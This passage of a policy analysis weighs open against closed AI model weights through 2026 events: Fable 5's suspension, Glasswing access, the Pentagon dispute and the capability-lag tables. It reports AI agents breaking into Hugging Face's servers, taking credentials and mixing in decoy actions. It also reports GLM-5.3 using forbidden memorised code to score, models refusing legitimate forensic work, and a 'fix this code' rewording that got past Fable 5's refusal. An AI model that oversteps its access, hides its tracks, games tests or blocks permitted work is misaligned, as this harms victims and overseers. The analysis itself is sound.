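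Casper and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which filtering training data significantly reduced what models knew about biological risks. Models trained on filtered data also resist relearning harmful behaviour from a few examples, which is an advantage over refusal training. Kyle O'Brien, one of Casper's co-authors, led one of the studies. His team's filter worked in several stages and used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, so cost need not be an obstacle. But it discarded many harmless documents.

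Filtering does not always work. Another 2025 study found that it had been ineffective in gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of the filtering, but developers often do not disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to do it, which makes the results hard to compare.

The evidence so far suggests that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well on a niche topic, where a model may be able to fill the gap from related material. It does little to reduce general tendencies such as toxic language.

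Larger models may need more thorough filtering, because they may learn more from each example that slips through. The data is in many languages, and the developer may discover an error only at the end of a long training run and might then have to start again. Even a perfect filter could fail if a model inferred dangerous facts from harmless ones. An attacker with enough relevant data could also train the missing knowledge back in, or give the model the documents to read.

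Filtering can still help against biological misuse. A novice who needs a model to explain a technique is unlikely to have the data to teach it that technique first. A state laboratory might have the data, but it also has its own experts. Filtering would therefore most hinder the people who would gain most from an unfiltered model.

Hacking is a harder case for filtering training data. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely intertwined with useful ones, such as offensive hacking with defensive security. A model that had never seen a software flaw would be poor at fixing one. Models can also learn to hack by practising, as GLM-5.3 did, and removing documents from the training data would not remove a skill learned that way.

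Modular training might avoid some of these problems. The developer leaves the dangerous material in the data but tries to confine what the model learns from it to one part of the weights. It can then remove that part before publishing the rest, and perhaps offer the complete model to vetted customers. A developer that used filtering would have to train two models to get both versions.

In July, Amodei pointed to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, but his post for Anthropic gave no results. The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November reports success only at small scale. Modular training works only if the dangerous ability stays in its own part of the model. Knowledge of a particular virus might be separable from the rest of biology, but hacking draws on the same understanding of code as ordinary programming, so a developer that removed all hacking ability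 might be left with a model that few programmers would want.

No published method yet reliably keeps hacking skills out of a strong open-weight coding model. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concludes that the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities at all. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose staff used GLM-5.2 to help defend the company, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

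## What happens when one company or government can cut off access

A company that builds on a hosted model depends on the host to keep the service running and accept its requests. Withdrawing a model or refusing someone access protects the public when the model or the user is dangerous, but it can also leave lawful users without a tool they need. In 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and automatic filters blocked requests from the victims of a break-in. Anthropic also decided which organisations could have its best hacking model and which military uses it would refuse.

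### The order of 12 June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. A Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic would need a licence to export them, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed.

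The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic cut them off too. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. That evening, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. At 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived, the script got an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8. Willison published the log in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

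The dispute began with a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also hosts its models. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues when Amazon's researchers asked, but pointed out flaws when they asked it to "fix this code". In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Lutnick and other senior officials.

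*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened next. David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the bypass as enabling a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass. It argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, no company could release a new frontier model. It did not object to the government having power to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

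Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter by 16 June, organised by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from the people who find and fix flaws before attackers reach them. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos explains that Fable 5 could show that a flaw was exploitable, which defenders also need to know. Only the Mythos models could turn such a demonstration into a complete, autonomous attack. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted any future restriction to allow time for repairs and go no further than public safety required.

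Anthropic's later tests support its objection. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. If the results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 because of this bypass removed only a capability that attackers could still get by downloading another model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they do not address Lutnick's stated fear of foreign military intelligence. A foreign intelligence service would have had good reason to want Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

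The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a customer who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the weights or the code. Treating that exchange as the export of a model would stretch the existing rules. On 18 June, members of Congress sent the Commerce Department a letter asking for its legal authority and factual basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

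Open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says this is because a model can't be contained once anyone can download it. The government could therefore act against Anthropic because the company had kept control of its model.

### Z.ai's launch and the terms of return

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the shutdown. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports that Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and stressed how open his own model was. The company's shares closed 32.8 percent higher the following Monday.

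A developer cannot build a frontier model overnight, so Z.ai must have been preparing the launch already. The share price reflects investors' expectations rather than how many customers switched. Anyone who did switch that weekend still depended on a host. Chang reports in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model* that Z.ai first offered GLM-5.2 through a subscription and planned to publish the weights later that week. Until then, Z.ai could have cut off its subscribers just as Anthropic had.

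Access to the American models returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

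By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments may improve safety. But Anthropic had just submitted paperwork to list its shares, and Bove observes that the risk of another shutdown would have been a concern during the sale, so the company had strong reasons to settle whether or not the order was justified.

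If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, customers who had downloaded them could have kept working through the shutdown. The danger would also have been much greater, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anyone able to strip out Fable 5's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos 5, and Anthropic could not have made them use its new classifier.

Businesses could have got through the 19-day suspension without Fable 5's weights by using Anthropic's other models, which stayed available, or a weaker open-weight model kept in reserve. Greenberg Traurig's legal analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model had particular reason to worry. It advises companies to find out which of their tools call a restricted model and to check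 any substitute before switching.

### Forensics at Hugging Face

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into some of Hugging Face's servers and gained access to internal data and credentials. Hugging Face's security staff did not yet know who was responsible. They had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 actions what the intruder had done, which credentials it had touched and which actions were decoys.

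Hugging Face staff used AI models to analyze a security incident. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, but the filters on commercial models blocked those requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and within hours finished work that would usually take days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models that refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

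Some of these refusals resulted from a tradeoff Anthropic chose. The company said in June that it sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It had made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the classifier it added to end the June shutdown blocked still more requests. The June order may therefore have made Fable 5 less useful to Hugging Face a month later, though it was not the only cause of the refusals, because Opus also refused.

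In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, accepts that models need guardrails but objects that no leading provider offers genuine investigators a verified way around them. OpenAI did have a programme for vetted defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, and added Hugging Face to it after the break-in.

Verified access would probably have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had obtained it beforehand from a provider whose filters recognised this kind of work. It would also have given the staff a stronger model than GLM-5.2. Applying during an attack is much less useful because the provider has to check the applicant while the intruder is still active. The provider has to be careful, since a criminal could pose as a victim or steal a vetted defender's account.

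Even with vetted access to a hosted model, Hugging Face would have had to send the logs, which referred to live credentials, to an outside firm. With GLM-5.2, none of that data left Hugging Face's servers. The outside firm might have been OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack. According to Forlini, OpenAI's staff began to see signs of this only on the weekend of 18 July, after Hugging Face had gone public. The logs might have helped OpenAI recognise its agents sooner, but Hugging Face would have been giving evidence to the party it was investigating.

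The open-weight model helped because it was already public and Hugging Face had the hardware and skills to run it. Many victims lack those resources. Tom's Hardware writes that GLM-5.2 needs a cluster of business-grade processors or a workstation with a very large amount of memory. A small hospital would have to rent such a machine during an emergency, which would mean sharing its evidence with the machine's owner. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model before they need it.

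GLM-5.2 would have been just as available to the intruder, and in government tests it refused none of the tasks that involved building an attack. That did not matter here because the attack came from a closed developer's own test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Open weights provide that access to every attacker as well as every defender. Hugging Face's disclosure is more cautious and states that the episode is no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

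The same break-in shows why a developer needs to be able to withdraw a model. One of the models involved was an internal prototype more capable than any model OpenAI had released. OpenAI deactivated it, encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access. Two members of Congress soon introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), but such a switch would work only on models that someone still controls.

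### Who received Mythos

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations early access to its strongest hacking models so that they can find and fix software flaws. By April 2026 some security executives were warning that Mythos was dangerous. According to The Next Web, some of them also signed the June letter asking for access to Anthropic's models to be restored. These positions are compatible if one thinks that trusted defenders should have such a model and the public should not, but someone must then decide which defenders to trust.

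At first Anthropic decided who got access. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Many people depend on these companies' software, but the companies also have large security teams of their own. On 13 May members of Congress wrote to the national cyber director asking for a plan to expand "controlled defensive access" for trusted defenders (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). Seger and colleagues had already suggested letting an outside body choose the recipients.

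For a few days in June, the Commerce Department decided who could have access, using a list that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, could change at will. The government's political and strategic interests replaced Anthropic's commercial interest in that decision. When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government over its other partners, including those abroad.

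If Mythos's weights had been public, nobody would have needed to be on an access list to use it. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program could have searched it for flaws on the same day as Microsoft, and no official could have taken the model away. But criminals could have started that day too. Such a model can find a flaw quickly, while writing a fix and installing it on millions of machines takes much longer. Mythos could also carry out complete attacks, which defenders need to do far less often than they need to find flaws.

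Glasswing is therefore the strongest of these cases for withholding weights. The head start is useful only while attackers have nothing comparable, and within three months of Mythos 5's launch, GLM-5.3 roughly matched it at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them. A larger programme with published criteria could have used that time better, since attackers cannot use flaws that partners fix before the gap closes.

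Anthropic's critics saw a contradiction in its position. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* points out that in June the company argued that restricting a model takes it away from people who follow the rules while the capability remains available elsewhere. Defenders of open weights made the same argument in July, but Anthropic did not sign their letter. The best answer, which the article also gives, is that Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it could still monitor and correct, which is different from publishing one that nobody can withdraw. That distinction is sound for Mythos but much weaker for the bypass that Amazon reported, since by Anthropic's own account an open-weight model could already do the same thing.

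### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without some of the company's limits, but Anthropic refused to allow domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk" on national security grounds. Rozenshtein considers the designation legally dubious, and the two sides were still in court over it in June.

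A closed developer can refuse a customer as powerful as the US military because the customer needs the developer's permission to use the model. With an open-weight model, the Pentagon could have removed any refusals and run the model on its own computers, whatever the developer's licence said.

Some people may not want a private company to decide, through its terms of use, what the armed forces can do, because an elected government answers to voters and courts. A military that depends on a supplier's continued consent is also seriously vulnerable in an emergency. Running a model on its own servers would remove that dependence, at least until the military needed a better model.

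But Anthropic's refusal was a check on two uses that many people fear, and open weights would have removed that check for every government, including unaccountable ones. The surveillance platform in Mali, which kept running on local models after Anthropic banned its builder, is an example of what can happen. Laws would still forbid some uses, but a law against domestic surveillance offers little protection in a country whose government writes the law to suit itself.

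One company's refusal is also a fragile protection. It fails if the Pentagon finds another supplier with fewer objections, and a government can put heavy pressure on the company that refuses.

Some people saw the June order as more of that pressure. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated having "kicked" Anthropic out of the Pentagon. However, the order followed a specific complaint from Amazon, an Anthropic investor, and the government lifted it within three weeks. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether the Pentagon dispute influenced Lutnick.

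A government could also punish an open-weight developer by refusing it contracts or blacklisting it, but it could not switch off the copies that customers already had. The punishment would fall mainly on the developer, whereas with a closed model it also falls on every customer. This gives a government more leverage over a closed developer. That leverage is useful when a model is dangerous, but an official who dislikes the company could abuse it. That same month, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, along with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

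### Whether a second supplier is enough

Advocates of open weights warn that a handful of AI providers are single points of failure. The June shutdown partly supports them, since one letter to one company cut off customers worldwide from two models in an evening. But the company did not fail, and its customers could switch to Opus 4.8 straight away, or to OpenAI or Google. Most of them probably lost quality and time rather than the ability to work.

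A second closed supplier protects a business against a fault, a price rise or a change of policy at the first. It gives less protection against restrictions by the US government, because the main developers of closed frontier models are all American. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A bank in Frankfurt that paid for both Claude and GPT would have been exposed to US restrictions on both.

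Nobody can remotely disable a downloaded model, but a government can still forbid companies to use it, and a law-abiding bank would have to comply. US officials were reportedly considering such a ban on Chinese open-weight models in July. A bank could therefore lose a Chinese model through a legal ban or an American one through an export order, though the two governments are unlikely to act against the same bank at once. Keeping one of each costs more and requires testing both, which is easier to justify for a payment system than for a tool that drafts emails.

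How much a business should spend on this depends on how often such interruptions happen, which cannot be estimated from these four cases. They are known because they made news, and all of them took place in the first seven months of 2026 and involved American companies. Anthropic was the developer in three of them and supplied the models that refused in the fourth. The Pentagon dispute and the June order may also be connected, in which case they are not independent examples.

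Measuring how often users lose access to hosted models would require a count of all orders, withdrawals and wrongful refusals, compared with how long the models worked normally. Judging whether the power to cut off access does more good than harm would also require knowing how many attacks it prevented, and prevented attacks rarely leave a record. Developers could publish the number of verified defenders their filters turn away. Government orders are harder to count because the Commerce Department can issue them in confidential letters to individual companies. The public learned of the June order within hours because Anthropic announced it and had to explain why Fable 5 had stopped working. A company that received a similar order about an unreleased model might never have to disclose it.

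## How large a lead closed funding buys, and how long it lasts

Closed developers have far more money than developers that publish weights, and their best models are better, but on most measures they lead by only a few months. Selling access helps pay for this lead, as defenders of proprietary models argue, but it is not the only source of funding.

### Revenue and spending

Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure alone, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, which cited a draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed. Z.ai's revenue that year was $105 million, according to CAISI, so Anthropic's was about 44 times as large.

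Anthropic's sales did not cover even its computing costs in 2025, so investors paid for much of its research in the hope of later sales. Sales have since grown to cover nearly all of the company's running costs. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for that quarter.

Anthropic still wants outside money to grow. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company raised $65 billion in one funding round. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said companies at the frontier "are just going to need access to capital". The draft prospectus lists at least $518 billion of computing commitments over about ten years, and Anthropic must pay around 80 percent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. A company with commitments this large would find it hard to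 give its best model away.

Open-weight developers earn little relative to how much their models are used. Mozilla's figures give them a third of AI usage but 4 percent of the revenue, which may exaggerate the gap. Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* gives the same share of revenue but about a fifth of usage. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also puts usage at 20 percent, citing Mozilla's own report.

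The lower figure fits the prices better. If open models do a fifth of the work for 4 percent of the money, closed models earn six times as much for the same work, which matches the average price difference the Linux Foundation found. If open models did a third of the work, closed models would earn twelve times as much. The foundation's data come from OpenRouter and leave out companies that run a model on their own servers and customers who buy directly from Anthropic, so the true share could be higher or lower.

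The effect is strongest for Chinese developers. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and notes that it is hard to make money from models that anyone can download for free.

But money does not guarantee a strong model. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a spring 2026 blog post from Second Thoughts, counted five companies that had been able to spend billions of dollars on a cutting-edge model. It judged that three of them, including Meta, were having little success.

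### What a training run costs in computing

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

Open-weight developers use even less computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, which were among the strongest open models last winter, each used between 4×10²⁴ and 6×10²⁴ operations. A Claude model just under Kaplan's limit would have used about 20 times as many.

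A bigger training run does not reliably produce a better model. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025, took 5×10²⁶ operations, about 86 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out six months later and scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

Kaplan's post suggests one reason. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan argued that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, can improve a model greatly without changing how well it predicts text. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training, the stage that includes this practice, took about 5 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's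 computing in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026.

These figures weaken the argument that only a company with billions in sales can afford to train a frontier model, but they do not show that frontier research is cheap. Kaplan's limit covers training a model that Anthropic released, and excludes failed experiments, salaries and the computers that serve customers. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer a few months behind can skip some experiments, because the leader's models have already shown what is possible.

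### Who else pays for open weights

Z.ai's revenue would cover little of the cost of frontier development, but its shareholders can fund the rest. CAISI reports that the company was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion by 17 July, about 620 times its 2025 revenue. It has also announced plans to list in Shanghai. Its investors presumably expect large sales eventually, so this funding also depends on the prospect of revenue.

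Other open models come from companies that make their money from other businesses, such as Nvidia and Meta. Amazon, which rents out computing power, published the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks it first among American open-weight models. Sales of proprietary models may also fund some open releases, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

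Mozilla reports that the European Union, Canada and India also invest public money in open AI, and public institutions built K2 Horizon and Apertus. But K2 Horizon is far weaker than the leading open-weight models.

Most of these backers can change their minds, as Meta did twice in 2026. Their funding has kept open-weight models within a few months of the frontier, but none of them has yet paid for one that leads it.

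### How far behind open-weight models are

To measure the capability lag, researchers take an open-weight model's test score and find out when a closed model first reached the same level.

AISI did this for hacking in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones suited to a data analyst to ones that require ten years' security experience. It also had the models carry out attacks on simulated company networks, including the 32-step attack described earlier, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on software, science and mathematics as well as hacking.

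Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which is built from about 15 tests, most of them about constructing exploits. Raschka compared general ability on a fixed scale from Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, combined 17 tests, eight of them with unpublished questions.

| Source | Ability | Comparison | Lag |
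|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 fell between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
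| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed, public tests | First open and closed models to reach each score | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed, private tests | First open and closed models to reach each score | 8 to 10 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they measure the lag on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no stronger open model had appeared. Barry also counted back from the time of writing, but when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, that model was roughly four to six months behind its nearest closed rivals, which is close to AISI's range. The lag at release is more useful to defenders because it measures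 how long they had before attackers could download the same ability.

The choice of tests matters more. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 92.9 percent on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview 80.1 percent. Strong models score close to the maximum on many public tests, so those tests can show little difference between them. *How far behind are open models?* also suggests that open-weight developers train on public test questions or very similar tasks.

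Irregular found a related problem when it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), memorised code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even though Irregular had forbidden it. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so the problem affects both sides of the comparison.

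The true lag on private tests may be shorter than the measured 8 to 10 months, for three reasons. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and has access to most of its problems. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early score.

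Open models tend to fall further behind on long tasks. In the 32-step attack, the best American models reached step 28.5 on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 step 11, according to UK AISI and CAISI. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so an attacker who could tolerate repeated failures might still succeed against a weakly defended network.

The testing company Vals found a similar pattern when it compared a DeepSeek model with a version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only to approved customers. DeepSeek scored 73 percent overall and GPT-6 Sol scored 81 percent, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder scenario, where a model had to break into one company's network to reach another's, DeepSeek met 21 of the 31 objectives and GPT-6 Sol met 27.

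The gap between open and closed models may be wider on ordinary office work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and open-weight models struggled even with those.

Researchers disagree on whether the lag is growing. The lag AISI measures in hacking has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it found through most of 2025. Epoch AI's average lag for general ability was three months in its earlier analysis and has been four since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The lag may have shrunk in hacking and grown slightly elsewhere, but the measures are too rough to tell.

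Estimates of the closed models' lead in particular skills have quickly become outdated. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported in July that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media, speaking of exploit generation, "Nothing open-weight is close to that." Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 for Mythos Preview. On Epoch AI's broader hacking index, GLM-5.3 scored 160 and Mythos Preview 165, while the leading closed models had reached 171.

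All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Raschka counts only models on public sale and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face was stronger than anything OpenAI had released, so open models lag behind what closed developers have built by longer than the table shows.

### What a new release adds to existing danger

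The marginal risk of a release depends on the difference between what an attacker could do the day before it and what the same attacker could do the day after. The comparison should include only tools the attacker can use. A gated model such as Mythos 5 hardly counts, and a closed model with good filters counts only as far as attackers can get past the filters.

By this standard, Kimi K3 added a moderate amount of hacking risk in July. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench in the joint British and American tests, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but it never gained full control of a target. GLM-5.3 added more risk a month later. Kumari reports that on one of Anthropic's internal tests, GLM-5.3 took control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks, all of which GLM-5.2 had failed. If another developer had published an equally capable model in September, its marginal risk would have been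 small.

A cheaper model can add risk even if it is no more capable. At list prices, one attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Anthropic's researchers gave the small GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and the model combined the flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40.

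### Time for defenders to prepare

AISI calls the lag preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a model with similar capabilities and no working safeguards.

Some evidence suggests that defenders use this time. According to a summary of a paper reproduced by Mediafax, 13 large American companies that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing disclosed about 120 percent more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month, compared with 267 Chinese technology firms without access. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the increase was only about 40 percent. The paper counts disclosed flaws rather than installed fixes, and Anthropic chose the participants, which may already have been unusually good at finding flaws.

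A longer lead gives defenders more time to fix software flaws before attackers get a model that can find them too. As a hypothetical example, suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and defenders who have the model fix half of the remaining flaws every three months. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after three months, attackers can exploit 500 of the flaws, compared with 250 if it appears after six months. The share of flaws left unfixed is ½^(m/3), where m is the lead in months.

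In practice, defenders have less time than this. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3 used patches that had not yet reached users to build exploits for six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Attackers can therefore use a fix to find the flaw. If fixes in the example took a month to reach users, a six-month lead would leave about 315 flaws open and a three-month lead about 630.

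The speed of repair matters as much as the lead. If defenders fixed half of the remaining flaws every six weeks, a three-month lead would leave only a quarter open, the same share as a six-month lead at half that speed. Giving more defenders access to gated models might therefore protect the public as well as a longer lead would. But an attacker may need only one flaw, so even 250 remaining flaws are dangerous, and programmers keep adding new ones.

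The argument is weaker for biology, because a lead of a few months is too short for defences that Amodei expects to take years. Anyone who wants to withhold weights because of biological weapons needs a way to keep weapon-making ability out of open models for much longer, such as filtering the training data. AISI's estimates of the lag cover only hacking, not biology.

### Distillation and the supply of chips

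A developer that distills a closed model gets some of the results of the leader's research without paying for all of it. Sales of access to closed models therefore fund the lead but also help shorten it, because any customer account could be used to collect training data. A closed developer that sold no access would be harder to copy, but it would need another source of money.

It is hard to tell how much of the catching-up is due to distillation. The White House alleges that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Because of the June suspension, Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 launched on 16 July. At the rate of the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has described, Moonshot could have collected tens of millions of exchanges in that time. But Kimi K3 must have been in training for longer than that, so distilling Fable 5 cannot fully explain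 it.

The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's weak hacking scores support the accusation. One possible explanation is that Fable's filters block most hacking requests, so its answers could teach a rival little about exploits. GLM-5.3 learned to find flaws partly by practising, and rules against distillation would not stop a developer from training a model that way.

Better software around a model can shorten the lead too. Semgrep asked models to find a common type of flaw that lets users see other people's data. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent with only a simple prompt, while the best Claude model running in Anthropic's coding tool scored 37 percent. Dennison told SC Media that the software guiding a model towards the right code made more difference than the choice of model.

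American officials hope to lengthen the lead by restricting China's supply of chips. Qian considers the shortage of advanced chips and memory the main limit on Chinese developers, and argues that cheap electricity cannot make up for it. Estimates of the gap vary. 80,000 Hours gives the United States about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, while Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven. Some restricted chips may still be reaching Chinese developers. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the restrictions cover.

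Even a 16-to-one advantage has produced a lead over China of only about six months, by 80,000 Hours' estimate. Stricter controls might extend that lead, but they would not slow American open-weight developers. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. Without Chinese models, the open-weight lag on Raschka's measure that day would have been about six months instead of about three.

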